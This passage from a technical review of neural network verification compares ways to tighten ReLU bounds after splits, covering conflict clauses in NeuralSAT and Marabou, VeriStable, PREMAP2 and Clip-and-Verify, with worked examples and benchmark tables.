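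Narrowing the input box can tighten the bounds of every neuron, including those in the split neuron's own layer and earlier layers. But a split often doesn't narrow the box. In the hand-worked network above, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 narrows neither input's range, because each input can still take its lowest value if the other takes its highest. An image has hundreds of pixels that can compensate for one another in this way, so a single split will rarely narrow the range of any of them.

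SAT researchers advise against checking every variable for an implied value because it takes too long. Duong and colleagues found that the equivalent check in NeuralSAT had an average overhead of only about 4 percent, with a median of 2 percent. These figures probably cover only finding the implied phases, since the solver already computes the hidden bounds to bound the output.

When NeuralSAT backtracks, it erases every phase whose label is higher than the level it returns to. It then builds the next linear program from the remaining phases, so it uses no outdated bounds.

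### Conflict clauses

A contradiction also gives the solver information it can use in other branches. Suppose the solver fixed neuron 5 as inactive at level 3 and neuron 1 as active at level 6, and these two phases alone cause the contradiction. It then stores the rule "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active", known as a conflict clause. The choices at levels 4 and 5 did not contribute to the contradiction, so the solver returns directly to level 3 and makes neuron 1 inactive. Whenever it fixes neuron 5 as inactive in another branch, it can use the clause to make neuron 1 inactive without computing any bounds.

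The clause is valid in every branch because it contains all the assumptions it needs. Elsaleh and colleagues build this into their definition, which requires the original query to logically imply the clause. A recomputed bound does not include its assumptions, so it may be false in other branches. In NeuralSAT's example, a ≥ ½ holds only where b is active. At the input (1, −2), b is inactive and a is −½, so f = 1. If the solver copied a ≥ ½ into the inactive child, it would derive f ≥ 1½ there, which is false. In another network, the same mistake could lead the solver to verify a property that does not hold.

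Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) state the corresponding rule in *PICID* for their tool, which joins Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. A derived bound applies only below the point in the tree where the solver derived it. The solver can still keep the implied phase by attaching the assumption it depends on. "If b is active, a is active" holds for the root problem and can be written as the clause "b is inactive or a is active". The clause omits the number ½, because clauses contain only phases.

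Shorter clauses prune more, since fewer phases have to match before a clause takes effect. PICID shortens them using the proof of each contradiction, which is a set of weights on the linear constraints, related to β-CROWN's multipliers. It keeps only the splits that the weighted constraints depend on. In NeuralSAT's example, the contradiction in the active child doesn't depend on the phase of a, because ReLU(a) ≥ a in either phase, so the clause is just "b is inactive". The other child gives the clause "b is active", and the two clauses together prove the property.

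In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause contained 16 phases. They point out that such a clause rules out 2^62,448 phase combinations. This is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, and the clause fixes a phase only when the search has already repeated 15 of its 16 phases.

*DeepCDCL* (2024) describes another extension of Marabou with conflict clauses. It learns them in a separate thread, so the search doesn't have to wait, and puts them in a pool shared by several solvers.

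### Finding dependencies in advance

A solver can also look for such rules in advance. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced Venus, a verifier that formulates the problem as an integer program and uses dependencies between ReLUs to prune the search tree. A dependency is a rule such as "if b is active, a is active", which also means that if a is inactive, b must be inactive. Once the verifier has a dependency, it can apply the rule after any relevant split without bounding every layer again. Venus combines these dependencies with input splitting and a form of interval propagation.

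A list of dependencies between pairs of neurons can't fully replace recomputing bounds, because it misses phases that follow only from three or more splits together.

Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, build a similar list before the search. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU first as active and then as inactive, tightens the bounds with a fast method, and records every phase that this forces. If one phase of a neuron leads to a contradiction, the neuron must be in the other phase everywhere. A SAT solver combines the recorded rules during the search and can close a subproblem before the verifier computes any bounds for it.

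The trials can also tighten the root bounds. Every input puts the ReLU in one of its two phases, so for each neuron the looser of the two trial bounds is valid for the whole problem, and every subproblem can inherit it. In the network worked by hand, fixing z₁ as inactive lowers the upper bound on p to 1, but fixing it as active leaves the bound at 2, so the root bound stays at 2.

Each round of trials takes two tightening passes per unstable neuron, and Davis and Wu say that running a round in every subproblem would take up most of the search time. Their method repeats the trials only when the search is back at the root and has proved new phases there since the last round.

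They added the method to Marabou with PICID's conflict clauses and to α,β-CROWN, which has its own version of such clauses:

| Solver | Benchmark | Properties proved, before and after | Timeouts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Aircraft collision avoidance | 99; 124 | 40; 15 |
| Marabou | Handwritten digits | 102; 137 | 122; 85 |
| Marabou | Text classification | 242; 266 | 238; 235 |
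| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91; 92 | 9; 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88; 90 | 18; 16 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95; 97 | 35; 33 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131; 135 | 26; 22 |

The trials took 19 percent of Marabou's time on the digit networks and at most 6 percent on every other benchmark. On the text benchmark, Marabou found 575 counterexamples, down from 596. Davis and Wu attribute this drop to the changed search order.

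The gains are much larger for Marabou than for α,β-CROWN, although the two solvers ran on different benchmarks and α,β-CROWN started with fewer unsolved properties. The results measure the whole method, including the tighter root bounds and a step that shortens conflict clauses, so they don't show how much tightening after splits contributes.

### Experiments on tightening

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of tightening during the search. It extends NeuralSAT into VeriStable, which adds a slower tightening step to the existing one. VeriStable selects up to 64 unstable neurons with a bound close to zero and uses Gurobi to tighten their bounds, taking the current phases into account. For each neuron, it first tightens the bound nearer to zero. If that bound reaches zero, the phase is known and VeriStable skips the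 other bound.

The test set contained 51 robustness properties of digit-classification networks with about 700 to 5,100 neurons. Each run had a time limit of 900 seconds. Duong and colleagues switched three additions on and off: the tightening step, parallel processing of many subproblems, and restarts that keep the learned clauses.

| Configuration | Properties solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
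| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| Tightening | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel and tightening | 38 | 431 s |
| Parallel and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

Tightening nearly tripled the number of solved properties when the search ran in parallel. It fixed few neurons on average, though the number varied widely, and it was most effective early in the search. An implied phase near the top of the tree removes the most subproblems, so a verifier may do best to tighten more thoroughly there than further down.

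This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tightening after splits. VeriStable also runs the step at the root, so some of the gain may come from better root bounds. And all six configurations recompute the hidden bounds with auto_LiRPA during the search, so the experiment compares two strengths of recomputation rather than recomputed bounds with inherited ones. The chosen properties also favour methods that shrink large trees, because Duong and colleagues removed every property that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds.

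Work on Marabou from 2025 and 2026 doesn't fill the gap. *Learning to Split* compares rules for choosing the next neuron to split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* changes only the first bounding run, at the root, by using constraints that link two or three neurons. DeepPoly still does all the tightening after splits, because repeating the slower method would take too long. Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries with the tighter root bounds and 202 without them. With such constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because computing them took so much time. These results concern only the root bounds, and most of the networks use activation functions other than the plain ReLU.

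None of these experiments compares a solver that tightens bounds after splits with the same solver using inherited bounds. The case for tightening in Marabou and NeuralSAT therefore rests on indirect evidence and on the reasoning that tighter bounds can force the phases of more ReLUs.

### Why the policy suits a processor better than a GPU

Marabou runs on CPUs, and in 2024 its developers still listed GPU support as future work. Each subproblem takes a long time because the linear solver has to search for a solution. In the runs by Davis and Wu, Marabou without their method averaged 12.8 seconds and 16 search states per proved property on the digit networks, or about 0.8 seconds per state. On the three CIFAR networks, α,β-CROWN took two to three milliseconds per subproblem on a GPU. Because the networks differ, these times can only be compared by order of magnitude.

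If computing a new set of hidden bounds takes five milliseconds, it adds less than 1 percent to Marabou's time per state, so by the break-even rule it reduces total time if it removes even 1 percent of the states. For α,β-CROWN, it would roughly triple the time per subproblem, so the tree would have to shrink to about a third of its size to break even.

Conflict clauses are also more useful in a search that handles one subproblem at a time, because it can learn from each contradiction before it starts the next branch. A GPU search starts thousands of branches in one batch, before any of them has produced a clause. VeriStable collects its clauses at the end of each round and can use them only from the next round on.

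A depth-first search also needs less storage, because it only has to record how the bounds changed along its current path. A batch search that recomputes bounds needs a separate set for every open subproblem. For the 3,172 hidden neurons of the Base network, one set takes about 25 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so 100,000 open subproblems need about 2.5 gigabytes. If the subproblems all inherit the root's bounds, they can share one set and store only their splits.

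VeriStable combines the two approaches. Duong and colleagues ran it on a machine with a GPU and a 64-core CPU. The GPU bounded many subproblems at once while Gurobi tightened the bounds of a few dozen selected neurons on the CPU.

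## PREMAP2: cheap updates forwards and backwards from the split

PREMAP2, the tool from Björklund and colleagues, recomputes intermediate bounds after every split without using a linear programming solver or tuning multipliers for the hidden neurons. One ordinary propagation pass updates the layers after the split. A formula with a few operations per neuron updates the input box and the layers before the split. Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 with and without this tightening and found only a small difference.

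### Approximating a set of inputs

PREMAP2 approximates the preimage, the set of inputs in the box that lead to a given output, rather than trying to prove a property for the whole box. In one of its uses, an attacker may recolour a small patch of a traffic-sign photograph, and the preimage contains every colouring for which the network still recognises the sign. Certifying 90 percent of the colourings is useful even if the network misclassifies some of the others.

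The method starts from CROWN's linear bound, f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box. The original tool, PREMAP, keeps this inequality, whereas an ordinary verifier keeps only the minimum of its right-hand side. Since f(x) ≥ 0 wherever a·x + c ≥ 0, the condition a·x + c ≥ 0 defines a flat-sided region of certified inputs. With several rival classes, the tool needs one such condition for each. If the region covers too little of the preimage, the tool splits on a ReLU and computes a region for each child. The search ends when the regions together cover a chosen share of the preimage, which was 90 percent in most of Björklund and colleagues' tests.

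Both tools run β-CROWN on each child, but tune α and β to enlarge the certified region instead of raising the lowest value of the bound. They estimate this region's volume by counting how many random inputs fall inside it. With linear upper bounds on f, they can also compute a region that contains the whole preimage.

In the first preimage paper by Zhang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN returned no answer within its 300-second limit on a digit-classification network with a perturbation of 0.04. The preimage method took three seconds to find two regions that appeared, based on random samples, to cover the entire box. This doesn't prove robustness, because random samples can miss a small gap.

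### Choosing neurons and drawing samples

In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) left the other neurons' intermediate bounds unchanged after a split. They note that tightening those bounds could matter more than removing the split neuron's own triangle relaxation, but that doing so with a linear programming solver would take two runs per hidden neuron. They instead applied β multipliers to the output bound, and report average precision gains of up to 58.6 percent on a digit-classification task.

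PREMAP2 also benefits from tight intermediate bounds when choosing which neuron to split. PREMAP splits the neuron that divides the samples most evenly, whereas PREMAP2 adds up four scores for how much error a neuron's relaxation contributes. Three of these depend on the neuron's interval, including the triangle's widest gap, −l·u/(u − l), so an outdated interval distorts the total, as it does in BaBSR. In the hand-worked network, when z₁ is split inactive, the gap for p is 2/3 with its inherited interval and 1/2 with the recomputed one. The score with the largest weight in PREMAP2 averages over sampled inputs instead, so it is less sensitive to loose bounds.

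Sampling is specific to this task, where PREMAP2 needs samples in every subproblem to estimate volumes, tune α and β, and score neurons. Each split divides the samples between two children, so after ten even splits the default of 2,000 leaves about two per subproblem. PREMAP2 therefore draws new ones. It first picks random points in the input box and rejects those with the wrong phases. If the box is much larger than the subproblem, it rejects nearly every point, so a tighter box saves work. When it rejects too many, PREMAP2 starts from a point it already has and takes steps in random directions, staying within the linear bounds on the split neurons. These bounds can admit points outside the subproblem, so it also checks the phases of each sample drawn this way.

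### From the split back to earlier layers

Suppose PREMAP2 splits on a neuron with pre-activation z. Backward substitution from that neuron goes through every earlier layer to the input. At each layer, it gives linear lower and upper bounds on z in terms of that layer's pre-activations v₁, v₂ and so on. At the input layer, the v's are the network's inputs.

In the active child z ≥ 0, so the upper bound on z can't be negative:

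a·v + b ≥ 0.

In the inactive child the lower bound can't be positive, which gives the same kind of inequality after a change of sign. Each v_i also has a known interval [l_i, u_i]. To find what the inequality implies for a single v_j, move all the other terms to the right:

a_j v_j ≥ −b − (sum of a_i v_i over all i ≠ j).

This condition is weakest when every other term a_i v_i is as large as its interval allows. Call the sum of those largest values c_j, where each term is the larger of a_i l_i and a_i u_i. Dividing by a_j gives

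v_j ≥ −(b + c_j)/a_j if a_j > 0,

v_j ≤ −(b + c_j)/a_j if a_j < 0.

If a_j is zero, the inequality gives no information about v_j. Otherwise, PREMAP2 keeps the tighter of the old and new bounds. Dividing by a coefficient close to zero is numerically unstable, so Björklund and colleagues add padding in that case, which loosens the bounds slightly.

The order of the updates doesn't matter because no update changes a bound that another update uses. If a_i is positive, c_j uses the upper bound u_i, but the formula can only raise the lower bound l_i. If a_i is negative, c_j uses l_i, and the formula can only lower u_i. A GPU can therefore update a whole layer in parallel, and applying the same inequality a second time changes nothing.

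For example, take the subproblem of the hand-worked network with z₁ ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0, where both inputs are in [−1, 1]. Combining p ≥ 0 with the upper bound p ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ gives 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.

- For x₁, the other term is at most 0.5, so x₁ ≥ −0.5/1.5 = −1/3.
- For x₂, the other term is at most 1.5, so x₂ ≥ −1.5/0.5 = −3. The old bound of −1 is tighter and stays.

Over the smaller box, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ is at least −4/3, which is what exact minimisation under the constraint gave earlier.

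The formula doesn't always match the exact result. Over the same smaller box, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is also at least −4/3, but the inequality implies that it is at least −2/3. The box can't represent the slanted edge that the constraint cuts. (In this subproblem the split on z₁ has already raised the bound to zero, so nothing is lost.)

The choice of layer also matters. Written in terms of the first hidden layer, the same upper bound is p ≤ z₁ + z₂/2, with z₁ in [0, 2] and z₂ in [−2, 2]. The formula then gives z₁ ≥ −1 and z₂ ≥ −4, which improves neither interval. These intervals allow z₁ = z₂ = 2, which no input in the box produces, so the inequality has more slack than at the input.

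### When the backward update has an effect

Let M be the largest value of a·v + b over the current intervals. Then b + c_j equals M minus the largest value of a_j v_j, and the formula cuts the interval of v_j to a width of at most M/|a_j|. This is an improvement only if

|a_j|(u_j − l_j) > M,

that is, if the term a_j v_j can vary by more than M on its own. In the example M is 2, the term for x₁ varies by 3 and the term for x₂ by 1.

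This condition is hard to meet when many variables contribute. If a neuron depends equally on n inputs, each term varies by 1/n of the neuron's range, so the active child gains only if u is less than 1/n of the width of [l, u]. That limit is a quarter of the width for a controller that balances a pole on a cart from four measurements. It is under 4 percent for a 3×3 patch with three colour channels, where n is 27, and under 0.04 percent for all 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 colour image. The inactive child needs −l to be equally small. Real weights are uneven, so some inputs will meet the condition more easily.

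### Does fixing a neuron always tighten the later layers?

After the backward update, PREMAP2 runs ordinary linear bound propagation for the layers after the split. This pass uses the neuron's fixed phase and the tighter earlier intervals, but no β multipliers. Björklund and colleagues say its bounds are looser than those from full β-CROWN optimisation but much faster to compute. PREMAP2 still tunes α and β when bounding the output.

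In their first preimage paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that the certified regions of two children together cover at least the parent's region. The proof uses the result mentioned earlier, that a split never loosens the later bounds inside the child. For a split of the input box, they argue for this result layer by layer. Smaller intervals for one layer give tighter lines for its ReLUs, and substituting these lines gives tighter bounds for the next layer. For a ReLU split, they replace the neuron's two lines with its exact function and substitute that instead.

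The argument assumes that each new relaxation lies inside the old one over the new interval. The new upper line always satisfies this, because it joins two points on the ReLU's graph that are both on or below the old upper line. The new lower line αz may not, because two such lines with different slopes cross at z = 0 and each is below the other on one side. For a neuron that remains unstable, the assumption therefore holds only if α stays the same, which neither CROWN's rule nor tuning ensures.

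A ReLU split can also loosen bounds at the substitution step. In the active child, h = z is at least as tight as h ≥ αz wherever z ≥ 0. But the verifier then replaces z with a linear lower bound, which can be negative even where z is positive.

For example, suppose the hand-worked network has output g = ½ + ReLU(p). At the root, with α = 0, the bound ReLU(p) ≥ 0 gives g ≥ ½, which certifies the whole box. In the child with p ≥ 0, the verifier replaces ReLU(p) with p, for which its linear lower bound is −1. This gives g ≥ −½, which certifies no inputs, not even (1, 1), where p = 1. The linear bound gets worse at inputs inside the child, whereas in the earlier example, where recomputation loosened a bound to −3, the damage came from inputs outside it.

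Setting β = 1 for the constraint p ≥ 0 restores g ≥ ½, and so does keeping the parent's linear bound, which remains valid in the child. In the later PREMAP paper, Zhang and colleagues make the weaker claim that a split typically refines the region, but that locally tighter bounds don't guarantee a larger total volume.

### What the ablation measured

Björklund and colleagues tested patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels at random positions in 32×32 photographs. One network was fully connected, with three layers of 300 neurons, and the other was convolutional. Each run had ten minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti. PREMAP2 processed two subproblems at a time and PREMAP, which doesn't support batches, only one. For traffic signs, the share of tasks that reached 90 percent coverage and the average time were:

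| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32%; 420 s | 79%; 146 s |
| Convolutional | 30%; 425 s | 68%; 221 s |

The table leaves out tasks that needed no splits. PREMAP2 is clearly the better tool, but these gains come from all its changes together, including the new neuron scores, the extra sampling and several shortcuts.

Björklund and colleagues ran an ablation that switched the tightening, the scores and the shortcuts on and off. It covered both types of network on traffic signs, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, but left out tasks that finished after the first optimisation. They plot average coverage against time and give no table, so the exact effect sizes aren't available. When the tool computed certified regions, the new scores helped most, and the shortcuts also helped a lot. They describe the effect of tightening as minor, because the extra computation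 offset some of the benefit, especially on convolutional networks. They suggest that switching it off may be better for larger networks. For regions that contain the whole preimage, the scores and shortcuts again helped most.

The layer sizes help explain the difference between the networks. A first-layer split can require up to 1,200 new bounds in later layers of the fully connected network, and up to 9,728 in the convolutional network, whose hidden layers have 28,800, 4,608 and 256 neurons.

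The ablation doesn't fully isolate the value of tighter bounds, because one of the shortcuts also fixes neuron phases, which leaves fewer for tighter bounds to fix. If every sample in a subproblem has the same phase at some neuron, the other phase is either impossible or confined to a tiny volume. PREMAP2 detects all such neurons with a single forward pass and splits on them together before it runs β-CROWN. When it computes certified regions, it can also discard any child that contains no samples from the preimage, since the result is still valid and loses almost no volume.

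### Using the updates in an ordinary verifier

An ordinary verifier can't discard a subproblem just because sampling finds nothing in it, since a counterexample may occupy almost no volume. It has to prove that the subproblem contains no counterexample, so a ReLU phase implied by tighter bounds is more useful to it than to PREMAP2. The ablation may therefore understate the benefit for ordinary verifiers.

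If the verifier recomputes the bounds of the split neuron's layer over the smaller input box, the backward update can find implied phases that β-CROWN's joint optimisation misses, such as the phase of b in the example from *Learning to Split*.

The forward pass is harder to justify in a fast search. In Björklund and colleagues' tests on five small control networks, PREMAP2's average time per subproblem works out at 54 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds when computing certified regions. β-CROWN took about 0.6 milliseconds on the Base network. The networks and hardware differ, but an extra propagation pass should add relatively little to times as long as PREMAP2's. If the pass brings PREMAP2 only a minor gain, it is unlikely to be worth running on every subproblem in a search that is a hundred times faster.

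For each child, the backward update takes one substitution from the split neuron and a few operations per earlier neuron, while the forward update can take thousands of substitutions. A verifier could therefore run the backward update alone and recompute bounds in other layers only if some interval has shrunk by a useful amount. This is most promising for controllers with a few inputs and for images in which only a small patch can change. Björklund and colleagues switch both updates on or off together, so their results don't show how well the backward update would work by itself.

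## Clip-and-Verify: tightening hidden layers without a new propagation pass

Most of the computation in PREMAP2's update goes into the forward pass, which derives new bounds for every layer after the split. Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, skips that pass. The verifier bounds the hidden neurons once at the root, as α,β-CROWN does by default, but keeps the linear functions that produced the bounds. After each ReLU split, it evaluates those functions again over the inputs that remain. On four image benchmarks, this cut the average number of subproblems by 35 to 90 percent compared with using inherited bounds, and the verifier proved two to seven more properties on each benchmark.

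### Keeping the linear functions from the root

Linear bound propagation produces two linear functions of the input for each hidden neuron, a lower function L and an upper function U, with

L(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the input box.

An ordinary verifier takes the minimum of L as l and the maximum of U as u, then discards both functions. Clip-and-Verify stores them for every unstable neuron. With 1,600 unstable neurons and 3,072 inputs, the stored functions take about 39 megabytes at four bytes per number, and all subproblems share one copy.

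A split only removes inputs, so both inequalities hold in every subproblem. The minimum of L over the remaining inputs is a valid new lower bound, and the maximum of U is a valid new upper bound. Neither bound can be looser than at the root, because the function is the same and the set of inputs is smaller. By contrast, a new propagation pass in the hand-worked network loosened the lower bound on p from −1 to −3.

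### Turning a split into an inequality on the input

A split constrains a hidden neuron, but the stored functions depend on the input, so Clip-and-Verify uses one of the split neuron's own stored functions to turn the split into a constraint on the input.

- In the active child, z(x) ≥ 0. Since U(x) ≥ z(x), every input in the child satisfies U(x) ≥ 0.
- In the inactive child, z(x) ≤ 0. Since L(x) ≤ z(x), every input in the child satisfies L(x) ≤ 0.

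The resulting inequality never removes an input that belongs to the child, though it may keep some that don't. Using the wrong bounding function would make the proof unsound. In the hand-worked network, the root functions for p are L(x) = −1 and U(x) = x₁ + 1. If the verifier required L(x) ≥ 0 in the active child, no input would qualify, and the verifier would close the child as empty even though p = 1 at the input (1, 1).

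For a neuron in the first hidden layer, L and U both equal z, so the translation is exact. Each split adds one inequality, so a subproblem ten levels deep has ten. The translation also works for activation functions other than ReLU, where a split may divide a neuron's range at a nonzero value.

### Relaxed clipping

Relaxed clipping, the faster of the two algorithms, uses each inequality to shrink the input box. It applies the formula that PREMAP2 uses for earlier layers, but only to the inputs. For a single inequality, the result is the smallest box that contains every permitted input. The verifier then evaluates all the stored functions over the new box, which takes one multiplication per input for each function.

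Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The output is f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the verifier has to prove f ≥ 0. At the root, z₁ lies in [−2, 22] and z₂ in [−13, 5]. In the child where z₁ is inactive, every input satisfies x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0.

- For x₁, this means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1.
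- For x₂, it means x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 6)/7. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7.

The new box has x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [5/7, 1]. Over this box z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7 = −19/7, or about −2.71, so its ReLU is inactive. Both ReLUs now output zero, so f = 0 and the child closes.

Inherited bounds would leave it open. With z₂ in [−13, 5], the upper line of its ReLU is 5/18 · (z₂ + 13), and even with the best β multiplier the output bound is only about −2.78. (Zhou and colleagues report −2 for relaxed clipping in this example, because they don't fix the phase of z₁ after the split. The example also covers only this child. In the other one the property is false: at the input (2, 1), f = −1.)

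The verifier can apply several inequalities to the original box in parallel and keep the tightest limits, or apply them in sequence, each to the box left by the last. Applying them in sequence may shrink the box further, but the steps can't run in parallel. If an input's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the subproblem is empty. In the earlier example of an empty child, with x ≥ ½ and x ≤ −½, relaxed clipping finds the contradiction in one step, whereas β-CROWN has to raise a multiplier by gradient ascent.

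### Complete clipping

A box can't represent a slanted edge. In the example, z₂ is largest over the new box at (1, 5/7), where z₁ is 2, so this input isn't in the child. Complete clipping avoids this error by optimising one neuron's stored function directly under the inequality.

For a lower bound, the problem is to minimise a·x + c over the box, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0. As in β-CROWN, the verifier adds the constraint to the function with a multiplier β ≥ 0, and every such β gives a valid lower bound. For a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε_j, the minimum of the combined function is

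D(β) = (a + βg)·x̂ − Σ |a_j + βg_j| ε_j + c + βh.

Since the problem is linear and the box is bounded, the largest value of D equals the exact constrained minimum if some input in the box satisfies the inequality.

The verifier can find that largest value without gradient steps. Like the bound on p in the hand-worked network, D is concave and piecewise linear. It bends at the breakpoints β = −a_j/g_j. Between breakpoints, the same corner of the box minimises the combined function, and the slope of D is the value of g·x + h at that corner. The search has four steps.

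1. Start at β = 0, at the corner where a·x + c is smallest. If this corner satisfies the inequality, the bound can't improve and the search stops.
2. Compute the positive breakpoints and sort them.
3. Raise β through the breakpoints in order. At each one, input j moves to the other end of its interval and the slope falls by 2|g_j|ε_j.
4. Stop at the first breakpoint after which the slope is zero or negative. The value of D there is the new bound.

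If the slope is still positive after the last breakpoint, no input in the box satisfies the inequality, so the subproblem is empty. Sorting the breakpoints takes the most computation, on the order of n log n operations for n inputs.

The same method gives an upper bound on z₂ in the example. In the child, z₁ ≤ 0, so z₂ ≤ z₂ − βz₁ for any β ≥ 0, and the verifier minimizes the maximum of the right-hand side over β. The breakpoints are 1/7 for x₂ and 5 for x₁.

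| Range of β | Corner with the largest value | z₁ at that corner | Slope of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/7 | (2, −2) | 22 | −22 |
| 1/7 to 5 | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| above 5 | (−1, 1) | −2 | +2 |

The upper bound starts at 5, falls to 13/7 at β = 1/7 and reaches its minimum of −3 at β = 5. The value −3 is the exact maximum of z₂ in the child, attained at the input (1, 1), and is slightly tighter than the −2.71 from relaxed clipping.

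The method is equivalent to the greedy solution of the continuous knapsack problem, which fills a bag with divisible goods, starting with those that have the highest value per unit of weight. The verifier starts at (2, −2), where z₁ is 22, and must reduce z₁ to 0 while giving up as little of z₂ as possible. Raising x₂ gives up 1/7 of a unit of z₂ for each unit removed from z₁, while lowering x₁ gives up 5. The verifier therefore raises x₂ to its upper limit, which reduces z₁ to 1, and then lowers x₁ from 2 to 1 to bring z₁ to 0.

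### Several splits at once

When there are several inequalities, D has one multiplier for each. Complete clipping uses coordinate ascent, which optimizes one multiplier at a time by sorting, while holding the others fixed. The verifier makes a single pass through the inequalities. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be the tightest.

Two splits in the hand-worked network show how the method can get stuck. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which together imply x₁ ≥ 0. Suppose some later neuron has the stored lower function x₁. With multipliers β₁ and β₂, its lower bound is

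−|1 − β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ − β₂|.

At β₁ = β₂ = 0 this is −1, and changing only one multiplier can't raise it. Setting both to ½ gives 0, the true minimum, but coordinate ascent never reaches that point. Relaxed clipping doesn't help either, since neither inequality alone shrinks the box.

The order of the inequalities can also affect the result. Zhou and colleagues start with those whose boundaries are closest to the centre of the box. In one aircraft collision-avoidance problem, this order improved about 4 percent of 471 million bounds. Half of those improvements were 0.03 percent or less, but the largest exceeded 4,000 percent.

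### What the stored functions miss

A new propagation pass would use the split neuron's fixed phase to tighten the later layers. The stored functions date from before the split, so they still contain that neuron's old relaxation.

In the hand-worked network, recomputation lowered the upper bound on p from 2 to 1 in the inactive child of z₁ and closed the child. Clip-and-Verify instead maximises the stored function x₁ + 1 subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The input (1, −1) satisfies this constraint and gives x₁ + 1 = 2, so the upper bound remains 2 and the output bound remains −0.133. The stored function still includes the upper line of z₁'s ReLU relaxation, which equals 1 at z₁ = 0, although the ReLU outputs zero everywhere in this child.

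No other split in that network helps clipping close a subproblem sooner, so the smallest tree with clipping has seven subproblems, the same as with inherited bounds. The smallest tree with recomputation has five.

Improvements also don't carry over from one hidden layer to the next. Suppose clipping narrows a neuron's interval from [−4, 4] to [−1, 4]. The verifier uses the resulting smaller triangle when it bounds the output, because each subproblem still gets a new backward pass from the output. But the stored functions of hidden neurons in later layers still contain the old upper line through (−4, 0) and the slopes α that suited the whole box.

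However, clipping can also tighten neurons in the split neuron's own layer and in earlier layers, and so find implied phases there. Clip-and-Verify thus uses the split constraint in every layer, while the fixed phase affects only the output bound. Zhou and colleagues don't compare the resulting hidden bounds or search-tree size with those from full recomputation.

### The cost of re-evaluation

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a full propagation pass can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. The network has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable.

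The ratio of about 33 is more informative than the times. De Palma and colleagues' Wide network has the same layer sizes, but recomputing its CROWN-based bounds added only about 10.5 milliseconds per subproblem in their batched search. Zhou and colleagues don't say which propagation settings or batch size they used in their example. Tuning the slopes for many steps, or processing one subproblem at a time, would take much longer than De Palma and colleagues' single passes.

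Clip-and-Verify compares complete clipping with linear programming solvers on the same bounding problems. The test uses one collision-avoidance property and records the average time per round and the average error in the bounds.

| Solver | Time per round | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 |
| Gurobi, 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 |
| Gurobi, run to the end | 2.50 s | 0 |
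| Complete clipping | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 |

Complete clipping was almost as accurate as Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and about 880 times as fast. Stopping Gurobi early saves little time because it spends most of each call on preparation. Zhou and colleagues also tried PDLP, a newer solver from Google that can run on a GPU. With a limit of 20 iterations, it took 6 seconds and returned no valid bound in 38 percent of cases.

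The error may be larger with ReLU splitting. In this test the verifier split the input box, and its inequalities came from the output bound, so their number didn't grow with the depth of the tree. ReLU splitting adds an inequality at every level, which gives coordinate ascent more chances to get stuck.

### Choosing which neurons to tighten

Complete clipping solves two problems per neuron in every subproblem, so Zhou and colleagues apply it only to the most important neurons in each layer. They rank unstable neurons with part of BaBSR's branching score. This part multiplies the widest gap in the neuron's triangle relaxation by the absolute value of the neuron's average coefficient in the output's lower bound. A positive average counts as zero, because a positive coefficient doesn't use the relaxation's upper line. The other neurons can still benefit from relaxed clipping.

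An experiment on CNN-A-Mix, a convolutional network for small colour photographs, shows how the number of selected neurons affects the search. The first row is ordinary β-CROWN with inherited bounds.

| Neurons tightened per layer | Images verified | Average subproblems | Average time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s | 0.69 ms |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s | 0.95 ms |
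| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s | 1.10 ms |
| all | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s | 4.37 ms |

Tightening every neuron saved about 1.7 levels of splitting, far more than the 0.1 to 0.4 levels that recomputation saved in De Palma and colleagues' tests. But each subproblem took more than six times as long, so the average time nearly doubled. Tightening 20 neurons per layer reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of about 1.4, but each one took about 1.4 times as long, so the average time hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues write that a moderate selection cut the time by up to 19 percent, but this is inconsistent with their table. The benefit was two more verified images, probably hard ones, which would raise the average time in the rows that include them.

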